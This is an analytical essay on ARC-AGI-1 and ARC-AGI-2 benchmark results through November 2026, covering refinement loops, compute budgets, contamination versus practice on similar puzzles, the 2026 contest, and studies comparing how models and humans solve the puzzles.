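TRM's scores also help test what made ARC-AGI-2 harder. ARC Prize wrote the new tasks around the failures of reasoning models, so those models' scores should have fallen more between the two versions than those of TRM, a small network that works quite differently.

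| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Fall on the logistic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.0% | 4.9% | 2.4 |
| Grok 4 | 66.7% | 16.0% | 2.4 |
| Custom system using Grok 4 | 79.6% | 29.4% | 2.2 |
| TRM | 44.6% | 7.8% | 2.3 |

All four systems fell by almost the same amount, as one would expect if the new tasks were simply harder for machines in general. Four systems are too few to prove this, and o3's fall of 3.6 doesn't fit the pattern unless its 3% score was low by chance or the later models had been trained on the new public tasks.

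The small networks also pose a problem for Chollet's definition of intelligence. If intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skill, a network trained from scratch on a thousand puzzles looks more intelligent than a language model trained on much of the internet. Chollet can reply that his definition refers to skill over a range of tasks, and that TRM's range is tiny. That seems right, but ARC contains only one narrow range of tasks, so an ARC score can't distinguish a system with narrow skills from one with broad skills.

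By the end of the 2025 contest, specialist systems had lost their advantage in accuracy. In 2024, a small network trained on ARC puzzles had done as well as a commercial model with a good search procedure around it. When ARC Prize published the 2025 results, the best verified commercial model scored 37.6% without any such procedure, while the specialist system NVARC scored 24%. The commercial model cost eleven times as much per task.

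## November 2025 to November 2026: how ARC-AGI-2 scores reached 95%

When ARC Prize published the results of its 2025 contest, the best verified commercial model failed more than 60% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. By November 2026, the best model failed about 4%. The table shows how scores rose over this period. Scores up to February 2026 come from ARC Prize's reports on the 2025 contest, from Poetiq, a company that builds software around other developers' models, and from Vahdati and colleagues, who cite ARC Prize's leaderboard. Later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of model scores.

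| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | Verified by ARC Prize |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 64,000-token reasoning setting | 37.6% | $2.20 | Verified by ARC Prize |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's refinement loop | 54% | $31 | Verified by ARC Prize |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | – | ARC Prize leaderboard |
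| Late 2025 | GPT-5.2, extra-high effort, in Poetiq's loop | 75% | – | Poetiq's own figure, not from the semi-private set |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | – | ARC Prize leaderboard |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 | ARC Prize leaderboard |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | – | ARC Prize results list |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | – | ARC Prize results list |
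| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | – | ARC Prize results list |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – | ARC Prize results list |

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* is for verified results, except for some unofficial ones marked as previews. The results list has no verification marks, effort settings or costs. Its score for DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 is the one ARC Prize verified at maximum effort, so the other scores are probably for maximum effort too. The GPT-5.6 entry covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. The 92.5% is presumably the score of Sol, the strongest, since a later version of Luna has its own entry at 59.6%.

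Because the costs are missing, it is hard to say how much computation the last ten points took. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the larger GPT-6.2 model at $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than its predecessor. At that price, a puzzle that took 50,000 output tokens would cost about $2, but the price alone isn't enough to work out how many tokens the model used.

The newest entry, from 20 November, is a small model from the start-up Thinking Machines that scored 49.3%, so GPT-6.2 still has the top score. GPT-6.2 leads GPT-6 by the equivalent of one task out of 120. ARC-AGI-1 can no longer be used to rank the leading models, because ten models on the list have exactly 98.5%.

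### The same model with and without a loop

Poetiq's result with Gemini 3 Pro is the clearest measurement of what a refinement loop adds, because ARC Prize scored the same model with and without the loop. The loops that Chollet and colleagues describe work like Jeremy Berman's 2024 program search. Software checks the model's candidate solutions against the demonstration pairs, and the results guide the next batch until one candidate reproduces every demonstration.

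The candidates can be Python programs or rules in English. E. Pang's system from the 2025 contest wrote Python and built up a library of reusable pieces. Berman switched from Python to English rules. A computer can't run an English rule, so a language model has to follow it. Software can still compare the grid the model produces with the known answer.

Feedback matters more when a puzzle combines several rules, as ARC-AGI-2 puzzles usually do. Suppose a solution needs three ideas and the model has a 10% chance of finding each one in any attempt. Blind sampling must get all three into the same program, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average. A loop that can detect when one idea works, and keep it, needs about 30 attempts if it finds the ideas one after another. The loop saves attempts only if the feedback can distinguish a partly correct program from a completely wrong one; otherwise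 it does no better than blind sampling.

Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31% at $0.81 per task, and Poetiq's loop raised this to 54% at $31 per task. That is a gain of 0.96 on the logistic scale for 38 times the cost, or 0.18 per doubling of cost. This is more than the 0.11 that o3-preview gained from extra samples, but less than the 0.46 that the released o3 and o4-mini gained from deeper reasoning. Poetiq reported a similar improvement with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task.

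So the targeted test-time compute reading was right about this case. The loop added 23 points without changing the model, and ARC Prize described the loops it had seen as domain-specific. The Decoder reported that, according to Poetiq, GPT-5.2 also received no special training or model-specific adjustments before it scored 75% in the loop. But Poetiq measured that score on different tasks, so it can't be compared with the 54%.

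The advantage didn't last. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% with no outside loop, matching Gemini 3 Pro's score with one. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 68.8%, and Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% for less than half of what Poetiq's loop had cost. In late 2025, adding a loop raised scores about as much as the next generation of models did.

One possible explanation is that developers built the loop into their products. Chollet and colleagues expected this, and they regard the models' own reasoning as a kind of refinement. They quote a passage in which Claude Opus 4.5 finds that a solution fails a constraint and decides to re-examine the arrangement. Developers can also train a model on records of its own searches, as a system called SOAR does, which puts some of what the searches found into the weights. If the later models improved this way, targeted search and general improvement are partly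 the same thing, and comparing scores with and without an outside loop can't separate them.

### Better models or bigger budgets

Changing only the effort setting is a second way to test how much the budget matters. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* has verified scores on the semi-private set for a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, dated 31 July 2026.

| Effort | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
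|---|---|---|
| Low | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| High | 87.0% | 56.0% |
| Maximum | 89.0% | 61.4% |

Going from low to maximum effort raised the score of DeepSeek's model by 15 points, or 0.62 on the logistic scale. In spring 2025, o3 had scored 3% at medium effort, which is 3.3 below DeepSeek's model at low effort on the same scale. The change of model therefore raised the score about five times as much, on that scale, as the change of effort. This fits threshold catch-up, which allows test-time compute to matter somewhat, better than it fits the view that the compute budget largely decides the score. The comparison doesn't show why the newer model was better. Low effort still includes some reasoning, and DeepSeek may have trained the model to reason efficiently about this kind of puzzle.

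The low cost of DeepSeek's model is more surprising than its score. At maximum effort, it cost $0.04 per ARC-AGI-2 task, about a fiftieth of what Claude Opus 4.5 had cost eight months earlier for a much lower score. In early 2026, Vahdati and colleagues had argued that leading models narrowed the gap between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 only by spending orders of magnitude more, and asked whether the field was closing the reasoning gap or hiding it with scale. DeepSeek's model, however, cost only twice as much per task on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1, where it cost $0.02.

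It also undercuts ARC Prize's December 2025 conclusion that efficiency, unlike accuracy, still needed new science. The average volunteer solved 60% of the tasks, and ARC Prize's lowest estimate of the human cost was $2 per task. A model that solves 61% at four cents per task has closed the efficiency gap at that level of accuracy, at least in dollars spent at test time. Chollet's definition of intelligence also counts the experience a system needed beforehand, and by that measure a model trained on a large part of the internet may still be far less efficient than a person.

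### Leaks, practice and general improvement

High scores on hidden puzzles have three possible explanations: the hidden tasks leaked into the training data, developers trained their models on public or artificial puzzles of the same kind, or the models became better at reasoning in general. Critics often call the first two "contamination", but a model that practised on similar puzzles can solve new ones of that type, while a model that memorised the answers has learned nothing useful. The three explanations predict different results on three tests.

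| | New ARC tasks that no company has seen | The same rules in a different notation | An unfamiliar kind of puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked tasks | Score collapses | Score falls sharply | No gain |
| Practice on similar tasks | Score holds | Score falls, unless the practice varied the notation | Little gain |
| General improvement | Score holds | Score holds | Clear gain |

The contest's 120 private tasks would suit the test in the first column, because no company that owns a commercial model should have seen them. Running the test on a company's own servers would expose the tasks. But DeepSeek publishes the weights of V4 Flash, so ARC Prize could in principle test that model on ARC Prize's own computers.

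The public evaluation tasks offer a rougher check. Their answers have been online since March 2025, so a model that had memorised ARC tasks should do very well on them. Of the first 30 on ARC Prize's page for DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, the model solved 18 at maximum effort, 18 at high effort and 11 at low effort. That 60% is close to its 61.4% on the semi-private tasks, so there is no sign that it had memorised even the public ones. It also did better with more reasoning, which a memorised answer shouldn't need. Chance affected the results too, since at maximum effort the model solved three tasks that it had failed at high effort and failed three that it had solved. This is good evidence against leakage for one model, but the comparison is of little use for GPT-6.2 or its closest rivals, because a model that solves 95% of the hidden tasks has almost no room to do better on the public ones.

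The evidence for practice is stronger. Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour names unprompted, which shows that its training included ARC material, though not how much the material helped. Developers had a motive to practise, since four of them (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI) reported ARC scores in the documents that accompanied their models in 2025. They also had the means. The winners of the 2025 contest needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24%, according to Vahdati and colleagues. The winners had to publish their methods, so any company could then produce as much practice material as it wanted.

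Developers have said little about whether targeted training produced these gains. OpenAI did disclose in 2024 that o3-preview had trained on 300 public tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026 and set a record on ARC-AGI-3, but Anthropic had not explained its gains, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The article calls targeted training plausible. It speculates that annotators could have labelled useful moves and failed attempts on similar puzzles, and that reinforcement learning could have rewarded the discovery of rules.

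A small model gives some idea of what practice can achieve without any general knowledge. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data alone. Training it and generating the answers took a little over four hours on one NVIDIA H100 processor. The network solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and eight such networks together solved about 80%. On ARC-AGI-2, the same method reached only 17% with one network and 22% with eight.

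These results show that a few hours of practice can produce a high ARC-AGI-1 score, so such a score is almost no evidence of general ability. A high ARC-AGI-2 score is better evidence, because practice alone got Cognizant's networks to only about a fifth of the tasks. That is roughly the share NVARC's much larger language model had reached using its artificial puzzles. The remaining 70 points or so seem to need something that small specialised networks lack. But a large language model may gain much more from the same practice, so the comparison doesn't show that general ability alone produced those 70 points.

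In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues explained the gains by arguing that current systems can reliably master a domain when the underlying model knows enough about it and the answers can be checked. ARC-AGI-2 meets both conditions, because examples of the format are plentiful and each puzzle comes with solved demonstrations. The researchers think people do not depend on domain knowledge in this way. This considerably revises the missing-ingredient view. They concede that the models reason, and they place the gap in unfamiliar domains, which a familiar benchmark can't test.

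A private set of unfamiliar puzzles can test the practice explanation. The Decoder describes one called Witness, which Guanghan Ning built from interactive puzzle games. Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On ARC-AGI-2, Opus 5 scored 90.4%, Fable 5 89.2% and Kimi K3 60.4%. The Anthropic models' lead of about 30 points over Kimi K3 did not carry over to puzzles that no developer could have practised on. The practice explanation predicts this result. But Witness requires exploration, which ARC-AGI-2 doesn't, so skill with static grids may not help much there. A private set of static puzzles in an unfamiliar format would be a fairer test.

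### Which models caught up

More than one company contributed to the gains of 2026. The table shows each developer's best ARC-AGI-2 score on ARC Prize's results list from September to November.

| Developer and model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Google, Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% |
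| Thinking Machines, Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek, V4.1 Flash 1017 | 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% |
| Inception, Mercury 3 Preview | 19 October | 88.5% | 61.8% |
| xAI, Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 90.2% | 61.4% |
| Meta, Muse Spark Open | 15 October | 89.0% | 57.5% |
| Reflection, Beam 1.0 | 16 October | 74.0% | 23.5% |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 15 October | 22.7% | 1.9% |

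Eight of the ten developers had a model above 50%. When ARC Prize published its 2025 results, no commercial model had verifiably reached that level without an outside loop. Several companies found what their models needed within months of each other, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that solving ARC-AGI-2 required a rare insight.

But not every new model scored well. Beam 1.0 did no better than NVARC's four-billion-parameter contest entry from the year before. NVIDIA's general-purpose Nemotron model scored 1.9%, far below NVARC's specialised model, which two NVIDIA researchers had built. ARC Prize counts missing answers as wrong, so a low score may partly reflect a model's failure to finish. Even so, the two results rule out the explanation that public ARC data had spread so widely online that any recent model would absorb it.

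Some developers' scores rose very quickly. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.4% on 21 July, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 89.2% six weeks later. The small Inkling model rose from 40.1% on 30 July to 81.7% on 5 November. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 72.9% in September and 78.1% in its October version, with no change on ARC-AGI-1. Adding ARC-like puzzles to the training would produce jumps this large between minor versions, but so would a better round of reinforcement learning on reasoning in general. Near the steep middle of the S-curve, a moderate gain in capability raises the score a lot.

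Models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 don't always rise and fall together. Kimi K3 and the October version of DeepSeek's model both score 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but DeepSeek's scores 18 points higher on ARC-AGI-2. Between versions 4.6 and 4.7, xAI's Grok fell from 67.1% to 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 while improving on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3. That fall is about seven tasks and may be chance. The gap between Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's model is too large to be chance, and suggests that something more specific than overall ability affects ARC-AGI-2 scores. An obvious possible explanation is that the models differ in their training on similar tasks. However, ARC-AGI-1 separates strong models poorly, so two models with the same score on it may still differ in overall ability.

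### The 2026 contest

The annual contest measures how far open methods can get with little hardware. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* again sets a target of 85% on the private tasks and offers $700,000 in prizes. This is the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 track, so the top entry will receive the grand prize even if it misses the target. Submissions closed on 2 November, and ARC Prize is due to announce the results on 4 December 2026.

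AlexNot, an entry whose score is already public, combines old and new methods and has no neural network (Case and Danger, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, 2026). It looks for short programs that reproduce the demonstrations with few errors, on the principle that the best explanation is the one that compresses the data most. It starts with a population of candidate programs and improves them by evolutionary search. Hand-written pattern detectors, based on the core knowledge needed for ARC puzzles, guide the choice of changes to try.

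AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per task. That is close to the 12.64% scored by the third-place entry in 2025, though that entry was tested on private tasks. ARC Prize had removed every task that the brute-force programs of 2020 could solve, so AlexNot's score shows that a better-guided search can solve tasks the old searches missed. AlexNot also left most of the contest's time unused, so Case and Danger could run NVARC's 2025 system alongside it. The combination scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, compared with NVARC's winning 24.03% a year earlier. Their paper doesn't give the entry's rank, so other entries may have scored higher.

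In 2024, small contest systems were level with commercial models in search loops on ARC-AGI-1. At the end of 2025, NVARC trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, the best commercial model without an outside loop, by about 30 points on ARC-AGI-2, or 1.3 on the logistic scale. Case and Danger's entry, at 31.53%, trails GPT-6.2, the best commercial model, by 64 points, or 3.9 on the logistic scale. The contest systems kept improving, but the general-purpose models improved much faster, as the general-factor view predicts.

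Spending at test time can't explain much of the difference. ARC Prize describes the contest as allowing about $50 of computation for 120 tasks, or 42 cents per task, and NVARC's entry used 20 cents per task. At four cents per task, DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored nearly twice as high as Case and Danger's entry. A company's price isn't a direct measure of computation, but the contest's budget was clearly large enough for a different model to score much higher. However, entrants can't use a model too large for the contest's hardware.

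Model size therefore seems to matter a great deal, although the leading companies' largest models may not be necessary. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, whose name indicates 27 billion parameters, scored 42.4% in August. It is about seven times the size of NVARC's main model and presumably a small fraction of the size of GPT-6.2, whose parameter count OpenAI has not published. Larger models also get more training data, longer training on reasoning and perhaps more practice on ARC-like puzzles, so the contest doesn't show which of these differences raised the scores. To isolate the effect of size, a developer would have to train models of several sizes on the same puzzles and give them the same budget at test time.

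## Controlled studies of how models and people solve the puzzles

An ARC score counts correct grids. A solver that finds the intended rule gets the same credit as one that uses a different rule that happens to produce the right grid, and a solver that knows the intended rule but miscopies one cell gets none. Researchers have tried to separate these cases by varying the puzzles, presenting them in other forms and asking solvers to state their rules.

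### Early tests on GPT-3 and GPT-4

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) presents puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten tasks with three test grids each, for a total of 480 puzzles. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) explains that many ARC-AGI-1 tasks are hard even for people, and that solving one task doesn't show a robust grasp of the concept behind it. ConceptARC's tasks are deliberately easy and use each concept in several ways.

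GPT-4 scored below 30% on 15 of the 16 concepts in ConceptARC. The program that won the first ARC contest did better, but people beat it by an average of 40 points. That program had beaten the runner-up by only two points in the contest but beat it by about 23 on ConceptARC, so two systems with nearly equal ARC scores can differ a lot in how well they handle simple concepts.

Xu and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, traced some of GPT-4's failures to the way text represents a grid. When a grid is written out row by row, the cells of a horizontal line stay together, but those of a vertical line are scattered through the text. To avoid this problem, they made one-dimensional puzzles, and GPT-4 did better on these than on ordinary ARC tasks. They then used a separate program to find the objects in each grid and describe them to GPT-4. This nearly doubled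 the number of ARC tasks GPT-4 solved and made its scores on the one-dimensional puzzles almost perfect.

So part of GPT-4's low score came from trouble reading the grids. However, the separate program also decided what counted as an object, and recognising objects is one of the core-knowledge abilities that ARC relies on. The experiment therefore does not show that reading the grids is separate from abstraction.

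A similar dispute concerned analogies between strings of letters, such as what ijk should become if abc becomes abd. Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3 matched human accuracy on these problems, as Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) recount in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. Lewis and Mitchell then changed the problems, for example by altering the order of the alphabet. People coped with the changes, but GPT-3 and GPT-4 did not. This result resembles Chollet's example of the Caesar cipher, but it comes from an experiment. However, an altered alphabet also requires the solver to look up positions in an unfamiliar list, and a model could fail at this even if it understood the analogy.

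### Human accuracy and human mistakes

In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 online workers on the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, giving most of them five tasks chosen at random. Participants had three attempts at each task and learned after each attempt whether it was correct.

| Attempts allowed | Training tasks | Evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% |
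| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% |

AI systems get two attempts, so they should be compared with the human two-attempt score of 60.2% on the evaluation tasks, rather than the three-attempt score of 64.2% that ARC Prize and others quote. Vahdati and colleagues cite the same study for a score of 77%, which is close to its result for the easier training tasks. The volunteers who tested ARC-AGI-2 also averaged about 60%, so people may do as well on it as on the first version, although ARC Prize recruited and paid its volunteers differently. About a quarter of the study's workers on the evaluation tasks dropped out, and depending on how they would have done, the three-attempt average could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%.

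The study also casts doubt on ARC Prize's claim that people need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task. LeGris and colleagues measured 6 minutes 39 seconds per attempt on the evaluation tasks, including drawing the answer. Even when they counted only pauses longer than five seconds in successful attempts, the average was 1 minute 37 seconds. People may therefore have needed little or no more time for ARC-AGI-2 tasks than for ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

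LeGris and colleagues compared the workers' mistakes with those of two systems from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple prompt and Greenblatt's program search with GPT-4o. About 27% of people's wrong answers had the wrong grid size, compared with 10% for Claude and 8% for the GPT-4o system. People were also more likely to submit a copy of a grid they had been shown. When the size was right, wrong answers from people and from both systems had about 19% of their cells wrong on average, but human and machine answers to the same task differed from each other in 25% of cells.

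LeGris and colleagues conclude that people and machines make substantially different errors, but the figures show only a partial difference. The human and machine wrong answers differed in 25% of cells. Two answers that each had 19% of their cells wrong, in entirely separate places, would differ in 38%, so some of the mistakes must have overlapped. Two people's wrong answers might also differ by 25%.

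They also argue that people are better at correcting themselves. A second attempt raised human accuracy on the evaluation tasks from 47.8% to 60.2%, but the GPT-4o system's only from 38.5% to 42%. This comparison is unfair, because the participants knew their first answer was wrong, while the GPT-4o system picked all its answers in a single vote.

The difference is clearer when results are compared task by task. The GPT-4o system failed 225 evaluation tasks that were each solved by at least one worker, and it solved only two that no worker solved. However, this compares the system with the best of about ten people on each task, not with a typical person.

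### Correct grids from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues tested three reasoning models from the first half of 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) on all 480 ConceptARC puzzles. Each model had one attempt at each puzzle and had to give both the output grid and a rule in words. The researchers classified each rule by hand as the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the demonstrations, or an incorrect one that did not fit them. They compared these with rules that people had written for the original ConceptARC study, in which participants saw the puzzles as images.

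In one task, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit representing their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another task, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude looked for the least frequent digits, picked the second smallest of them, and got the right answer.

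The table gives results at medium reasoning effort, with the models free to write and run Python code.

| Solver | Correct grids from text | Share of those with an unintended or incorrect rule | Correct grids from images | Intended rules from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 28% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
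| People | – | – | 73.0% | At least 54% |

Only about 7% of people's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. If that figure is right, o3's accuracy on text overstates how often it reasons as people do. But for another 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those answers relied on unintended or incorrect rules, the human share would be 26%, about the same as o3's. The classification also depends on judgement, and pairs of annotators agreed on 85% of the rules in a sample.

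Beger and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the comparison. People saw colours, so they could not have used the order of the digits, and nobody has tested whether they would take the same shortcuts if they had to read digits. An unintended rule is not necessarily a mistake, since two or three examples usually fit more than one rule. Such rules still matter for Mitchell's question about generalisation, because a rule that depends on arbitrary colour codes will fail if somebody recolours the puzzle.

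Switching from text to images lowered o3's accuracy by 46 points, but it lowered the share of all puzzles for which o3 stated the intended rule by only 17 points, from about 57% to 40%, calculated from the published percentages. Much of the failure on images was in working out the size of the grid or producing the answer. Across its four settings with text, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 412 of the 480 puzzles, or 86%, which is more than it managed in any one run. It therefore had most of the concepts behind these rules but used them unreliably, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it lacked them altogether.

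### Seeing the grid and finding the rule

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, argue that models fail ARC-style puzzles mainly because of errors in perception. They gave a model the same puzzle in two ways. In one, the model received all the images and answered directly. In the other, it first described each image separately, so that the descriptions could not reveal any pattern across images, and then tried to solve the puzzle with the descriptions added.

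On Mini-ARC, a set of puzzles on five-by-five grids, the descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 8% to 20%. A second experiment used ACRE, in which the solver works out which objects make a panel light up. A small model, LLaVA-1.5, scored 22% alone, 34.5% with its own descriptions and 82.5% with GPT-4o's descriptions. GPT-4o alone scored 93%. GPT-4o's descriptions closed most of the gap between the two models, which is good evidence that LLaVA's main problem on ACRE was perceiving the images.

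The evidence is weaker for the grid puzzles. Wang and colleagues read GPT-4o's reasoning on 50 Mini-ARC tasks and attributed 39 of its 44 failures to perception. They classified each failure by its earliest mistake, and perception comes first, so a failure counts as a perception failure even if the model would also have failed to find the rule. When GPT-4o had the descriptions, perception errors fell from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. It still failed about four-fifths of the full set. Writing descriptions also gives a base model extra computation before it answers, which may help for reasons unrelated to perception.

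The study also doesn't apply directly to most published ARC scores, because it used images and ARC Prize gives language models arrays of digits. Models reading digits have a related problem, as Xu and colleagues found with GPT-4, but reasoning models largely overcame it on easy puzzles. Without Python, o3 scored 77% on ConceptARC when the puzzles were given as text and under 6% when they were given as images. The low ARC scores of base models therefore partly reflected trouble with the format, and reasoning about the digits at length may have removed it.

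In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) treated each puzzle as a task of turning one image into another. They trained a vision network from scratch on ARC data alone, then trained it further on each new puzzle during the test. It scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1, about the human average. The result shows that a visual representation suits these puzzles and that solving them doesn't require language. It can't show why language models failed, because the network had been trained on ARC and the language models mostly had not.

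The weakness with images persisted in stronger models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a game in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens without rechecking empty ones. In one comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 from images and 0.99 when text accompanied them, although the text added no information. The models also did better with text on pattern puzzles called Raven's matrices, whereas people scored about 44% with text and 81% with images. However, the text and image versions used different puzzles, and only nine people tried the text version.

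*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that a model playing one level of an ARC-AGI-3 game wasted all its moves on objects that did nothing. The failure disappeared when the model was given a written briefing on what the screen showed, and the paper attributes the failure to perception. But the briefing also explained how the game's objects worked, which players are supposed to discover for themselves in ARC-AGI-3, so it removed some of the reasoning as well.

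### Symbols, new questions and new tasks

Several of these findings come from tests of older models. The comparison of human and machine mistakes used systems from 2024, the classification of stated rules used models from the first half of 2025, and the perception study on static grids used GPT-4o. The main experiments on 2026 models address different questions and do not repeat any of these three studies.

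The closest thing to a repeat is a small test on GPT-5.2, from late 2025. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in the public evaluation tasks with symbols such as ! and &, leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. The table shows the average of two runs at medium effort.

| Task set | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | 79.0% | 65.2% |
| ARC-AGI-2, public evaluation | 23.0% | 15.1% |

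Beger and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 had overfitted to the digits because it had trained on ARC tasks. We would expect practice on similar puzzles to cause a fall of this kind, but if the model had only memorised answers, it should have lost far more. It kept about four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score and two-thirds of its ARC-AGI-2 score, so most of its ability did not depend on the usual notation. The symbols may also have caused part of the loss, because they have other meanings in computer code and may be harder for a model to process in a grid. Testing the same symbols on grid problems unrelated to ARC would show how large that part is.

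*PotARCin* adds five tests to each of the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. A model must write a program for the puzzle's rule, judge whether five new examples follow it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The paper tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5, mostly at low reasoning effort. The models solved 63% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58% of them.

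Some of that drop is expected from requiring a model to pass every test, since one that passes each of five independent tests 88% of the time will pass all five only 53% of the time. To check whether the variety of questions mattered, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed everything. Asking five different questions exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when the same kind of question was asked five times. So most of these failures reflect general unreliability, and only about five percentage points come from varying the question.

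The study also reports that models contradict their own rules. When a model had written a correct program but got another question wrong, its wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. A low figure is expected, because a wrong answer can rarely agree with a correct program. The model also answered each question in a fresh session, without seeing its program. The result still shows that a model can find a rule in one session and fail to apply it in the next.

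Beger, Yi and Mitchell also wrote 50 new tasks, on which the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. The models had particular trouble spotting errors made by people, accepting between 47% and 71% of them as correct. These results may mean that the models depend on familiar tasks, but they may also reflect difficulty, since the researchers judged the new tasks to be harder than ARC-AGI-1. The researchers did not formally test people, who might also fail at least one of the five tests quite often.

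In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote software that generates new ConceptARC puzzles and used it to make 100 tasks for each of the 16 concepts. Every task has three demonstrations and ten test inputs, so a wrong rule is less likely to pass by luck. They tested only models with public weights. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test inputs, but solved all ten on only 23% of the tasks.

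Careless slips could explain only part of that gap. A model that had the right rule for 70% of the tasks but slipped on one grid in ten would solve 63% of the inputs, and all ten inputs on about 24% of the tasks, close to the real figures. But it would solve nothing on the other 30% of tasks, whereas Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one input on 93% of all tasks. On many tasks, Qwen3.5-27B must have had a rule that worked for only some inputs, or found the right rule only some of the time.

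The eight language models averaged 54% accuracy on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new tasks. The models may have trained on the original puzzles, which have been public since 2023, but the new ones may also be harder. On the original counting tasks, for example, o3 scored 80% and people scored 61%, while on tasks that involve cleaning up a pattern, o3 scored 47% and people scored 89%. Answers to the original counting tasks are often tiny grids, while clean-up answers reproduce most of a large one. In the new set, the solver has to draw the count over the input grid, and counting became Qwen3.5-27B's worst concept, at 33%. The form of the answer may matter as much as the concept, so a low score on counting tasks doesn't show that a model can't count.

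A small network of the type Hu and colleagues designed, trained from scratch on three examples per task, solved 18% of the test inputs. When trained on 24 examples per task, it solved 77%, more than any of the language models, which had seen only three. The network could learn these rules but needed far more examples than the puzzles normally provide.

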